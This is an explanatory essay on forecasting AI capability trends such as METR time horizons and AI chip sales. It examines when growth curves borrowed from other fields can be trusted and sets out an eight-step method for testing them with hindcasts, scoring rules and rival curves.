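Jonas Moss compared four curves on METR's data in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. He estimated each AI model's ability from its successes and failures on individual tasks, and fitted ability over time with a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off at a ceiling. A straight line in ability corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. All four curves fitted about equally well. The table gives the average date at which each curve reaches horizons of one month and 125 years of human work. Moss chose the longer horizon because some forecasts by the *AI 2027* team use it as the level needed to automate coding.

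| Path of ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levels off | almost never | almost never |

Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a fixed date. The data barely changed his initial estimate of that date. A METR researcher replied that including AI models going back to 2019 would favor the straight line or a slight upward bend. When Moss added them, the four curves still fitted about equally well, though none captured a visible kink in the trend around 2024.

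Moss judged each curve by how well it matched the models he had fitted it to. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used hindcasts, which come closer to what a forecaster needs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, fitted eight curves to the early data, measured their errors on models released over the next six months, then added one more model to the data and repeated the process. It did this for METR's horizons, for its own Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and for two other indexes, one built from mathematics problems and one from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

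On all but the WeirdML index, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. This supports Ge and colleagues' idea that reasoning was a separate technology, but shows no sign that reasoning was leveling off. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. On the WeirdML index, a single straight line forecast best. Epoch AI suggests this could be because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a separate analysis that converts results on these tasks into human working time, also found steady exponential growth, with a doubling time of 4.8 months.

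These hindcasts have limits. Epoch AI split reasoning models from other models in 2026, after the split was known to matter, and a forecaster in early 2024 could not have made that distinction. Six months is too short to distinguish the curves in Moss's table. None of the eight curves had a ceiling, so the comparison did not test a logistic. The slowest-growing curve was a straight line, which for METR's data means a constant doubling time.

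The 2024 break may also explain why the growth rate rose, without implying that it will keep rising. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January 2026 data, put growth at about 10 times a year, up from about 3 times before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, took up a sizable share of spending on computing. Spending on a new kind of training can grow very fast while it is small, but once it is a large share of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. In November 2026 METR's doubling time still implied growth of about 10 times a year.

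### Whether hours are the right scale

Whether a curve is exponential or hyperbolic depends on the scale used. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, argues that most benchmark scores can only rank models: a higher score shows that a model is better, but not by how much. If so, questions such as whether AI is accelerating have no answer until someone justifies the scale.

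METR's scale is better than most because an hour of human work is a meaningful unit outside the test. But Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, so equal distances on METR's logarithmic chart do not represent equal gains in ability.

They do not dispute the exponential trend, and one of their results supports it. They estimated each system's ability directly from which tasks it solved, then rescaled the estimates to match METR's chart. The estimates fell almost exactly on METR's published points. The steady rise in METR's chart is therefore probably real, but it may be a rise in ability that METR has expressed in hours. The conversion to hours matters for forecasting when AI will do a month's work, because METR's public tasks went up to about 30 hours and nobody knows how difficulty rises with length beyond that. If difficulty levels off, horizons could shoot up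 with little progress in ability, and if it rises more steeply, they could stall while ability keeps improving.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) disputes METR's trend using data that OpenAI and Google published on how AI performs in their own research work. At 80 percent success, forecasts that extend the trend using Epoch AI's index were 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times the horizon in Google's. For the strongest models of September 2026, the extended trend gave 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, implying a horizon of about 12 minutes on real work.

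A gap of this size is consistent with exponential growth. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the horizon on real work would trail the benchmark by a year and a half. METR has long said that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work, and that agents do worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the exponential would describe progress on tasks that a program can score but overstate progress on other work. But the record covers only four months at one company, and Naam compares the data with an extrapolation, not with horizons that METR measured.

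### Lindy's law

People who distrust all these forecasts often say that every exponential turns into a sigmoid. Scott Alexander, an essayist who co-wrote *AI 2027*, agrees but replies that this does not help predict when it will happen. World population growth did slow, but only after speeding up for centuries, and those who expected solar power to level off in the 2010s were far too early. When we don't know what will stop a trend, Alexander suggests using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue.

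One can derive a version of the law by assuming that an observer comes across the trend at a random moment in its life. Let T be its age and L its total lifetime. The fraction T/L is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next t years if L is less than T + t, which means that T/L is greater than T/(T + t). The probability of that is

1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

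METR's series began in 2019, so the trend is about seven years old. The chance that it ends within the next two years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22 percent, and it has an even chance of lasting another seven. The hazard rate is 1/(T + t), where T is the trend's current age and t is the number of years from now. It falls as the trend gets older, whereas a radioactive atom's hazard rate is constant.

The rule is useful for correcting logistic fits, which tend to put the inflection point at the present whatever the data. But it assumes that we are observing the trend at a random moment, which is doubtful for AI. METR began to measure time horizons because progress had become fast enough to worry people, and trends may attract the most attention when they are steepest, shortly before they slow.

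Lindy's law also leaves out evidence specific to the trend. In 1960 the acceleration in world population had lasted about 260 years, by Yakovenko's dating. The law would have given it a 3 percent chance of ending within eight years, and it ended in 1968. One failure doesn't refute the law, which allowed a small chance of that outcome, but the law also left out falling birth rates, which a demographer could have tracked. For AI, the comparable evidence includes the cost of computing and the speed-up in research, which point in opposite directions.

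The estimated chance that the trend ends within two years also depends on when the trend began. Counting from 2019 gives 22 percent. But the doubling time shortened in about 2024, and treating the faster growth since then as a separate trend, only three years old, raises the estimate to 40 percent.

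## What made some transfers work and others fail

The table compares the eight borrowings. An assumption counts as holding only for as long as the forecast needed it.

| Forecast | Where the curve came from | Assumption carried over | Did it hold? | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US population, 1920 | Growth in a limited space | Crowding slows growth towards a fixed ceiling | No | Ceiling of 197 million | 331 million in 2020 |
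| US oil, 1956 | Hand-drawn bell, later the population equation | A fixed recoverable total and a single peak | Until about 2008 | Peak in 1965 or 1970 | Peak in 1970, then higher output from 2018 |
| World population, 1960 | Game theory | More people means faster growth | Until 1968 | Infinite in late 2026 | 8.3 billion |
| Hard disks, 2009 | Computer chips | Density grows about 40 percent a year | Until about 2010 | Two-disk drive of 14 to 40 terabytes in 2020 | Under 5 terabytes |
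| World energy shares, 1970s | Competing species and products | New sources replace old ones in one market | Until roughly the 1970s | Gas at 52 percent in 2000 | 25 percent |
| Solar power, 2017 | Population growth | Growth is near its inflection point | No | Ceiling of 314 to 397 gigawatts | 2,397 gigawatts in 2025 |
| AI agents on long tasks, 2025 | Radioactive decay | Constant chance of failing per minute | Only roughly | 6 percent success at four times the half-life | About 20 percent on better-fitting curves |
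| AI time horizons, 2026 | Population growth (logistic) or the past trend (exponential) | Growth is near its inflection point, or doubling time is constant | Logistic no, exponential roughly so far | Ceiling of about 3 hours, or almost 20 hours by December | 27 hours in November |

The hard-disk forecast is a well-known failure from a large family. In hindcasts on dozens of technologies, exponential cost forecasts usually did much better.

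### Four kinds of error

Some forecasts failed because the limits they assumed later rose. Pearl's limit on the American population and Hubbert's limit on recoverable oil both rested on real scarcity, but farmers raised their yields, Congress loosened the immigration laws and oil companies learned to fracture shale. Such errors can take decades to appear. The United States passed Pearl's limit 47 years after he published it, and American oil output took 48 years to pass its 1970 peak.

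Other forecasters inferred a ceiling too early. The logistic fits to solar capacity and AI time horizons put a limit not far above the latest data, as such fits tend to do whether or not growth is about to slow. The data had never shown a ceiling, so these forecasts failed without any real limit having risen. The errors became clear quickly, within two weeks in the AI case. Pearl probably made both mistakes, since his ceiling was about twice the latest count, as expected from a premature fit, and the country's capacity also grew afterwards. The population counts aren't enough to tell the two mistakes apart.

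The 1960 population formula failed because the feedback driving growth stopped once richer families began having fewer children. Disk makers lost part of a similar feedback when flash memory took over some of their market. The end of a feedback is hard to see in the quantity itself, and world population stayed above the formula's predictions long after the feedback had stopped.

Every forecast extends past its data in time, but some also extend past the conditions that produced the data. Marchetti extended curves from decades of open competition among fuels into a period when oil faced little competition for much of its remaining market. The disk forecast went beyond the limits of the existing recording method. Ord's half-life curve was accurate near the half-life, where the data were plentiful, but much too low on tasks several times longer.

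### Whether the same process is at work

The strictest standard for borrowing a curve is that the assumption it is derived from must be true in the new field. The philosopher Paul Humphreys defends this standard in *Knowledge Transfer Across Scientific Disciplines* (2019). He calls a formula that scientists reuse across fields a "template", and he calls the assumptions used to derive it "construction assumptions". He argues that scientists should check those assumptions directly whenever they can, because a good fit is weak evidence about the process behind the data.

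Humphreys's example is preferential attachment, a model in which each new member of a network is more likely to connect to members that already have many connections. The number of connections per member then follows a power law. In 2005 Redner tested the attachment assumption on more than a million citations in the journal *Physical Review*, and it held for papers with up to a hundred citations. Researchers also apply the model to the World Wide Web, but Humphreys says there is no conclusive evidence that the web grew this way, and other processes produce power laws too. Pearl's curve also fitted, but his explanation for it was untested.

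In the 1960s, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse worked out how to judge such comparisons, using terms that go back to the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities between two fields, and the negative analogy consists of the known differences. The neutral analogy consists of whatever is true of the old field but not yet known to be true or false of the new one. The table applies these terms to three of the borrowings.

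| Borrowing | Positive analogy | Negative analogy | Neutral analogy at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies in a bottle to the United States | Reproduction in a finite space | Migration, new territory, better farming | Whether crowding lowers a nation's birth rate |
| Chips to hard disks | Shrinking parts, a mass market, industry targets | Heat can flip bits that are too small | Whether new recording methods would arrive on time |
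| Atoms to AI agents | Fewer survive as time or task length increases | Tasks differ, but atoms of one isotope do not | Whether the risk per minute is constant |

Pearl's mistake largely concerned known differences (the negative analogy), because the record of immigration and territorial expansion was available to anyone in 1920. Kryder and Kim's mistake concerned something still unknown (the neutral analogy). Everyone in the industry knew that disks would need new recording methods, but nobody could know in 2009 how late those methods would be.

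Hesse also set conditions for a sound analogy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). She required a causal link between the known similarities and the feature that a scientist wants to transfer, and she ruled out analogies in which the new field lacks something essential to the old one. She thought physicists' analogy between heat and a flowing fluid became unacceptable once they found that heat, unlike the fluid, is not conserved. A fixed supply of food and space is just as essential to the growth curve of the flies in the bottle.

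Shared mathematical form is not enough to meet these conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, in which "has the same color as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but this gives no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

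Most of the failures in the table fit the strict standard, since the forecasts went wrong when their assumptions did or soon after. But several of those assumptions were true when the forecaster borrowed the curve. For example, world population growth was still speeding up in 1960. An assumption has to hold until the forecast date, and the fact that it holds today is only partial evidence that it will.

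Requiring the same process in both fields is also too strict in some cases, because it would rule out useful forecasts. Pearl's curve was useful for forty years despite resting on a false assumption, though a straight line did nearly as well. The costs of beer and PVC fell by a fairly steady percentage a year without most of the causes that drove progress in chips.

### What travels with an equation

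Humphreys argues that an equation has no empirical content of its own. The preferential attachment model can describe citations if its points stand for articles, or social contacts if they stand for people. Everything the model predicts about articles or people comes from the way a scientist matches its parts to the world. If he is right, the model's success with citations is no evidence that it will work for social contacts, and Pearl's results with yeast and fruit flies were no evidence that his curve would fit the population of the United States.

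Methods for solving an equation can carry over from one field to another. In the 1920s Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra independently derived a pair of equations for predator and prey populations that rise and fall out of step. The economist Richard Goodwin published similar equations for employment and wages in 1967. When employment rises, workers become scarce and wages go up, which cuts profits, investment and eventually employment. Goodwin saw the analogy with Volterra's model but derived his equations from economic assumptions, and their coefficients, which are constant in Volterra's version, depend on other economic quantities. He could therefore reuse the mathematical methods without having to claim that workers and employers behave like predators and prey.

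Knuuttila and Loettgers, in *Magnetized Memories*, reply that this leaves out why scientists pick one equation over the many others that might reproduce the same behavior. They think scientists adopt concepts along with the equation. Their example is the Ising model, which treats a magnet as a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbors. Physicists adapted it to disordered magnets, and the resulting model contributed to John Hopfield's 1982 model of memory in networks of nerve cells. Researchers took the idea that interactions between small parts can produce large-scale order along with the mathematics, and used it to decide what to look for in the brain.

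Forecasters who borrow a growth curve also borrow its concepts, which can mislead them. A forecaster who fits a logistic curve looks for a ceiling, as the solar forecasters did. The concept of a half-life was more useful because Ord could use it to derive a fixed ratio between an agent's 80 percent and 50 percent time horizons, which later measurements could contradict.

Houkes and Zwart (2012), in *Transfer and templates in scientific modeling*, studied a transfer very similar to Marchetti's. After Fisher and Pry published their substitution rule, several researchers modeled rival technologies with equations for species that compete for the same resources. In what Houkes and Zwart call conformist transfer, researchers translate the biology term by term. A technology corresponds to a yeast culture, and a saturated market to an environment that can support no more yeast. Researchers also carry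 over the biological assumptions, so a stable environment becomes a market of fixed size.

In creative transfer, researchers use equations from one field to study something that may have no counterpart there. Saviotti and Mani (1995) began with an economic model that included obsolescence, learning by doing and the purchase of intellectual property. They introduced the competition equations only afterwards, to summarize the whole process, and looked for economic meanings for the terms.

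Marchetti's mostly conformist borrowing took over the idea of species in a niche but left the matching claim about customers largely untested. Farrell, who applied the competition equations to soldered cans and fountain pens in 1993, warned against reading the interaction terms as a measure of which technology performed better, because there was "no specific mechanism behind these equations". A forecaster can take an equation's solutions and vocabulary from another field without further proof, but needs new evidence that its terms correspond to something in the new field and that its assumptions hold there.

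### Whether a track record is enough

The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that scientists should judge a theory by its predictions rather than by whether its assumptions are realistic. In his view, assumptions are never realistic, and only predictions can show whether they are close enough for the purpose. The formula for a falling body, for example, ignores air. It gives almost exactly the right time for a compact ball dropped from a roof but a very wrong time for a feather, although the air pressure is the same for both. Friedman concluded that a theory must include a statement of where it works, and that scientists extend and correct this statement as they gain experience.

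On this view a forecaster may borrow a curve without knowing why it works, as long as it has predicted well in many similar cases. Farmer and Lafond make the strongest modern case. They assumed that all technologies follow the same kind of random process, each with its own average rate of change and volatility, and used no information about what was happening inside any industry. After inflation, a watt of solar capacity cost 2,330 times less in 2013 than in 1956, while coal prices had shown no long-run trend in 150 years. Their method uses these rates without explaining them. Its advantage is that its likely errors can be estimated from thousands of past forecasts. Farmer and Lafond could therefore estimate about a 5 percent chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

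Knowledge of the industry has not always led to better forecasts. Farmer and Lafond point out that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for decades, although they would still use expert opinion alongside their method. Unlike Moore's law, Wright's law suggests a cause for falling costs, but *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* found it only slightly more accurate. The difference seemed somewhat larger at the longest horizons, but there were few forecasts to compare.

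Exponential forecasts deserve some trust, even across technologies that work in very different ways, because of their track record. A single miss, such as the hard-disk forecast, does not refute this.

Pearl and Marchetti are harder to explain on this view. Pearl had logistic curves for yeast, flies and cantaloupes, and Marchetti and Nakicenovic had about 300 applications of their substitution model. Most of these were fits to data the researchers already had, and Friedman's argument gives no reason to trust such fits as forecasts. But Marchetti and Nakicenovic also had a fifty-year hindcast with small errors, and their forecast still put gas's share in 2000 at twice the actual figure. Defenders of the track record can reply that one hindcast of one energy system is little evidence, and that its designers knew the later data.

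It is fair to judge a curve by its record on similar cases, but that requires deciding which cases are similar. Farmer and Lafond could pool 53 technologies because each had a cost in money. There is only one world population, and no large family of measures resembles AI time horizons. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues fitted an exponential to 12 leading models. The fit was very close, with an R² of at least 0.96 (1 would be perfect). They avoided curves with more constants, which can easily overfit so few points. The exponential was a sensible choice, but they had no record of how well it had forecast similar measures.

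Ge and colleagues argue that forecasters must rely on knowledge of the field because such forecasts cannot in general be validated. Their own two-technology curve shows how hard this is, since it flattened after July 2026 while actual horizons kept growing. Over that period, extending a trend line worked better than reasoning about the component technologies.

### Whether the details matter

Another argument can justify a borrowed curve when the two fields have little in common. Batterman and Rice (2014) argue in *Minimal Model Explanations* that a very simple model can explain a real system without resembling it in most respects. The explanation is an argument that the details distinguishing the two do not affect their large-scale behavior. For example, the details of individual atoms may have no effect on how a fluid flows through a pipe.

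Humphreys cites the central limit theorem as an example of a justification that depends on explicit conditions. If many small, independent influences add up, their total roughly follows a bell curve, almost regardless of how each influence is distributed. A scientist can therefore use the bell curve for heights or measurement errors without tracing the causes of each height or error.

Several arguments for growth curves don't depend on the details of the particular case. Sahal's derivation of Moore's law from Wright's holds for any product whose production grows exponentially, and it is the best available explanation for why the same curve works for chips and PVC. Ge and colleagues proved that several maturing technologies can together produce exponential growth, whatever the technologies are. Hubbert also relied on such an argument when he said that the irregularities of thousands of oil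 fields would cancel out in the national total.

Variations in the output of individual oil fields cancel in the national total only if they are largely independent. Suppose a country has 10,000 equal fields and the output of each varies independently by 50 percent from its expected level. The national total then varies by only 50/√10,000, or 0.5 percent. But if a new technique raises output by 10 percent in every field, the total also rises by 10 percent, however many fields there are. Horizontal drilling and fracturing spread from one region to another, so their effects did not cancel.

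Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, objects that the minimal-model account may reduce to the ordinary view that a model explains by sharing features with the real system. The oil example supports this objection, because independence between fields is itself a feature that the model and the country must share, and somebody has to check that they do. Lange also objects that the account can't explain why a simple model explains a real system but not the other way round. That matters less to a forecaster, who only needs the two to behave alike.

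In his law of growth, Pearl assumed without proof that the differences between fruit flies in a milk bottle and people in a country did not matter, but those differences turned out to determine how the population grew. The early solar and AI ceilings have a similar weakness. Growth must eventually slow, but the timing depends on the details.

METR's exponential fares differently under the three standards. If the forecaster has to show the process behind it, the case is weak, because Ord's chain of steps justifies it only roughly. Its track record is one good year-ahead forecast, on a scale that few others closely resemble. The case from irrelevant details is more promising, because a succession of training methods could sustain the trend even if each method levels off. Successive recording methods sustained the hard disk trend in this way until one came late.

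## How to test whether a borrowed curve fits an AI trend

A forecaster can test a borrowed curve in eight steps. The first four come before any fitting, because someone who already knows which curve fits best can usually find a reason to prefer it.

### 1. State the generating assumption and check it

The forecaster writes down the process that would produce the curve, then looks for evidence of that process other than the curve itself. For a logistic curve, Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, asks for something that can multiply and competition for a limited resource. He also accepts a good fit over a large part of the curve as a justification in itself, though he is more confident when he can identify the resource. But Feller showed that other curves can fit the same data, which is a reason not to rely on fit alone.

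The forecaster should also ask what sets the ceiling and use other data to estimate its size. This is sometimes possible for a single company. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth of Anthropic's spending on computing at about fourfold a year, while the world's new AI computing capacity grows about 2.5-fold. If both rates hold, a company that buys 10 percent of that new capacity and increases its purchases fourfold a year will see its share rise 1.6-fold a year and reach 100 percent in just under five years. The company's growth must fall to the world's rate before then, even if its past growth has been steady.

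World production has no such obvious limit. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that AI models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply, so demand probably isn't what limits chip sales at present. Epoch AI says that investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that speeding up chip production would require dramatic economic changes. This makes a long acceleration unlikely but does not show where growth will stop. A forecaster should therefore treat the ceiling as unknown rather than take it from the fitted curve.

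### 2. Check that the scale means something

The same progress can follow different curves when measured in different units. A benchmark score out of 100 levels off near 100 whether or not AI systems have stopped improving, so an S-shaped curve fitted to it may reflect only the test's maximum score.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures computing power in H100-equivalents. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the number for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These figures use rated speeds, and real performance can differ. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Forecasters therefore have to specify which measure of "computing power" they are using.

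For scales such as METR's time horizon, Nguyen and Fithian suggest five questions. Do the tasks resemble real work? Are one difficulty score per task and one ability score per AI system enough to describe the results? Do the hours mean the same thing on every task, and did researchers measure them well? Do the hours predict which tasks AI systems can do? Do equal steps on the scale represent equal gains everywhere? Nguyen and Fithian tested only the last two, which is how they found the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

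The forecaster must also choose whether to fit the curve to the amount per period or to the running total. Modis fitted S-curves to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and to its cumulative revenue, and got very different forecasts. The right choice depends on whether the company is a passing phenomenon, like a single product, or a permanent one, and the forecaster cannot determine that from the revenue figures.

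Finally, the record must count the same things throughout. Epoch AI's chip data start in 2022 for Nvidia, in 2023 for Google and in 2024 for other designers. In the quarterly estimates, total sales rose from about 534,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 925,000 in the next quarter. Designers newly added to the data accounted for 59 percent of this increase. Fitting a curve to these totals would count the wider coverage as sales growth.

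### 3. Name rival curves

Several curves often fit the same data equally well, so a forecaster needs to compare the borrowed curve with others that give different forecasts. At least one of these should contain the borrowed curve as a special case. The Weibull curve was used this way to test Ord's half-life, because it becomes his exponential when one of its constants equals 1. Fitting the more general curve then shows how far the best fit lies from the borrowed curve, and with what margin of error.

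For growth without a ceiling, one convenient family is

dN/dt = aN^(1 + s)

Suppose a quantity's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size raised to the power s. If s is zero, growth is exponential. If s is positive, growth is hyperbolic, as in von Foerster's population formula, where s is about 1, and the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*, where s is about 0.15. If s is negative, growth follows a power law. For example, a quantity that grows with the cube of time has an s of −1/3. A forecaster can estimate s to see whether the data rule out exponential growth.

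For growth with a ceiling, a similar family is

dN/dt = rN(1 − (N/K)^c)

This curve is the logistic when c is 1 and approaches the exponential when K is very large. As c falls from 1 towards zero, the inflection point moves from 50 percent of the ceiling to 37 percent, as on a Gompertz curve. The list should include at least one curve from each family, which Epoch AI's list of eight did not.

### 4. Choose the error scale

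Most fitting methods minimize squared errors, and the forecaster can measure those errors in raw units or in logarithms. This choice can determine which curve fits best, as it probably did for the logistic with a ceiling of about three hours. The computing power of AI chips sold per quarter grew about 59-fold between the start of 2023 and the middle of 2026, so on the raw scale the same percentage error would count about 3,500 times as much in the last quarter as in the first.

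Fitting a curve to the logarithms of the data works better when errors are a roughly constant percentage, while raw values suit quantities whose errors stay about the same size, such as a score out of 100. A forecaster can often tell which applies beforehand from how the data were collected. Most of Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals for chip sales extend about 1.5-fold in either direction, which suggests using logarithms.

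A fit has to allow for real departures from the trend as well as errors in the records. Modis gives the example of Nobel Prizes, which the committees stopped awarding for part of the Second World War. The count for those years is undisputed, but it lies far below the trend.

### 5. Hindcast with a moving cut-off date

The forecaster hindcasts every rival from a series of cut-off dates, always the same time ahead. With only one cut-off, the winner might owe its success to where that date happened to fall. The typical error of each curve is

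√(average of (ln forecast − ln actual)²)

On this scale, a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two has an error of 0.69.

Epoch AI began its hindcasts only when each curve had at least four or five observations to fit. It measured errors at several distances, from the next AI model to twelve months ahead, but chose six months as the main one in advance so that it couldn't later pick whichever distance suited a favorite curve. It then left out observations in turn and kept every curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5 percent of these trials. This guards against a result that depends on one AI model, though it is not a formal statistical test. Epoch AI also repeated the comparison with four ways of selecting the data, partly because frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is.

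A hindcast should use the figures that forecasters had at the time, because nobody could have based a forecast on later revisions. When Modis updated his curve for AIDS in the United States after ten years, some of his old data points had changed by as much as 80 percent.

Forecasts that include probabilities need another kind of score. Nguyen and Fithian use proper scoring rules, which give forecasters the best average score when they state the probability they believe. One is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better. If an AI system succeeds on a type of task 70 percent of the time, a forecast of 70 percent scores 0.21 on average, a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 and a forecast of 100 percent scores 0.30.

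The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. It penalizes overconfidence heavily. A forecaster who gives a 99 percent chance to something that doesn't happen scores 4.6, while one who gives it a 50 percent chance scores 0.69.

When the record is too short for many hindcasts, forecasters often compare curves on the same data they fitted, using a score that penalizes each extra constant. A common one is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

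BIC = m ln n − 2 ln L

Here m is the number of constants, n is the number of observations and L is the likelihood, the probability of the data according to the fitted curve. The curve with the lowest score is preferred. With 15 observations, each extra constant adds 2.7 to the score and must reduce the sum of squared errors by about 17 percent to offset this. If two curves seemed equally plausible beforehand, a score lower by 2 corresponds to odds of roughly 2.7 to 1 in that curve's favor, and a score lower by 10 to roughly 150 to 1.

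The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) ranks only the curves being compared, so the top-ranked curve can still be badly wrong. It also cannot distinguish curves that diverge only after the last observation. For example, a logistic and an exponential fit almost equally well when a quantity has reached only 5 percent of its ceiling. BIC will usually rank the exponential higher because it has one fewer constant, so that ranking is not evidence against a ceiling.

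The usual BIC calculation also treats errors as independent. In a running total, each error carries over into every later figure, so twenty yearly totals contain much less information than twenty separate measurements. BIC therefore exaggerates the evidence. Epoch AI used BIC only to decide whether one of its eight candidate curves needed a break in its trend line, and ranked the curves with hindcasts.

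### 6. Look at the extremes

Rival curves tend to agree in the middle of the data, so the forecaster should calculate what each one implies at its ends and for related quantities.

For example, Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys has risen by about 49 percent a year since 2023. If the computing power of chips sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, spending on chips must therefore grow by about 68 percent a year. Buyers spent about $60 billion on chips in the last quarter of 2025, or $240 billion at a yearly rate. After ten years of 68 percent growth, spending would reach about $42 trillion a year, more than the United States economy now produces. The 2.5-fold growth will therefore almost certainly end before 2035, unless chips start to improve much faster. Like the infinity in von Foerster's formula, this calculation gives only a latest date, and the growth could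 end sooner.

The extremes are also where new data are most useful, as with the very easy tasks that decide an agent's 99 percent time horizon.

### 7. Report the spread across the surviving curves

The range around a forecast is usually calculated as if the fitted curve were the right one. When several curves pass the hindcasts, the differences between them are often larger than the range around any of them. Moss's four fits to METR's data, for example, differed on whether AI would ever reach a 125-year horizon. An average of the forecasts would match none of the curves, so the forecaster should give each forecast separately, with its hindcast error.

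Logistic fits tend to underestimate the ceiling. To offset this, Modis makes several fits with different weights on the data and keeps the highest reasonable ceiling. But readers then see only one ceiling and can't tell how much it depends on the weights.

An error range also needs a confidence level. Modis points out that an error of plus or minus 10 percent usually refers to 68 percent confidence, so the true value falls outside the range almost one time in three.

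### 8. Write down what would reject the curve

A forecaster who doesn't set a rule in advance for when a curve has failed can explain away almost any failure as a change in conditions, as Raymond Pearl could with his population curves. The rule should specify the quantity, the data source, a date, a threshold and the events that would excuse a miss.

Modis has a good principle for deciding what would excuse a failed forecast. His logistic forecasts hold under "natural circumstances", which include every type of event that occurred during the period of the data. When marketers asked him what would happen if a competitor launched a powerful new product, he replied that competitors had launched many such products in the past, so the forecast already allowed for another. Only something without precedent in the record, such as a nuclear war, would be an excuse.

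The threshold should reflect the expected error. Modis's forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low after ten years. When two critics publicized the miss, he replied that 18 percent was within the expected error at 95 percent confidence. This defense is fair if the forecaster publishes the error range with the forecast, but weak otherwise.

### How soon a ceiling becomes visible

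Suppose a quantity follows a logistic curve with ceiling K, and E is the value it would have if its early exponential growth had continued. The logistic is then

N = E/(1 + E/K)

When the exponential E reaches 5 percent of the ceiling K, the logistic N is about 5 percent below it. When E reaches 30 percent of K, the gap is 23 percent. As a fraction of E, the gap always equals N/K, the share of the ceiling that the quantity has reached.

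The gap is easier to see when the data scatter less. The last column of the table gives the largest typical scatter at which the gap would still be two standard deviations wide, assuming the forecaster has one observation and knows the exponential exactly.

| E as a share of the ceiling | Gap below the exponential | Doubling times before the inflection point | Largest scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 4.3 | 2.4% |
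| 10% | 9% | 3.3 | 5% |
| 30% | 23% | 1.7 | 13% |
| 100% | 50% | 0 | 35% |

AI data are usually noisier than the first rows allow. Epoch AI's intervals for individual chips imply a scatter of about 25 percent, although errors for different chips should partly cancel in the total. With that scatter, the gap would stand out only once sales reached 39 percent of their ceiling, which is less than six months before the inflection point at the current doubling time of nine months. METR's range for the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, implies a typical error of nearly a factor of two. A single estimate with that much error would not reveal a ceiling until the horizon had passed 70 percent of it.

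The forecaster has to estimate the exponential from the same data, which hides part of the gap between the two. For example, a forecaster might have ten yearly counts of a quantity that starts out doubling every year, with the last count taken when the true exponential reaches 30 percent of the ceiling. That count is 23 percent below the true exponential but only about 10 percent below an exponential fitted to all ten counts, because the slowdown pulls the fitted curve down. If the forecaster fits only the first seven counts and extends the curve to the tenth, the gap is about 20 percent, so a hindcast shows more of the slowdown than a fit to all the data.

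Estimating the ceiling takes longer than noticing a slowdown. Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, made some 35,000 fits to simulated data. They found that if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10 percent, the error in the ceiling is below 20 percent, with 90 percent confidence. Modis's 2007 article gives the confidence as 95 percent, but the lower figure is safer to use. With 10 percent scatter, a forecaster could notice a slowdown at about 18 percent of the ceiling, a little over two doubling times before the inflection point, but could not estimate the ceiling this accurately until the inflection point.

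These calculations assume that growth is logistic. Sandberg and colleagues constructed curves that stay exactly exponential up to half their ceiling, and these would show no gap until that point.

### Next year's growth in AI chips

Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. According to Epoch AI, it grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when the first ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Nvidia's new H100 chip set off a surge. The growth rate may have been constant since an exceptional 2023, or it may have been falling all along, as on a Gompertz curve.

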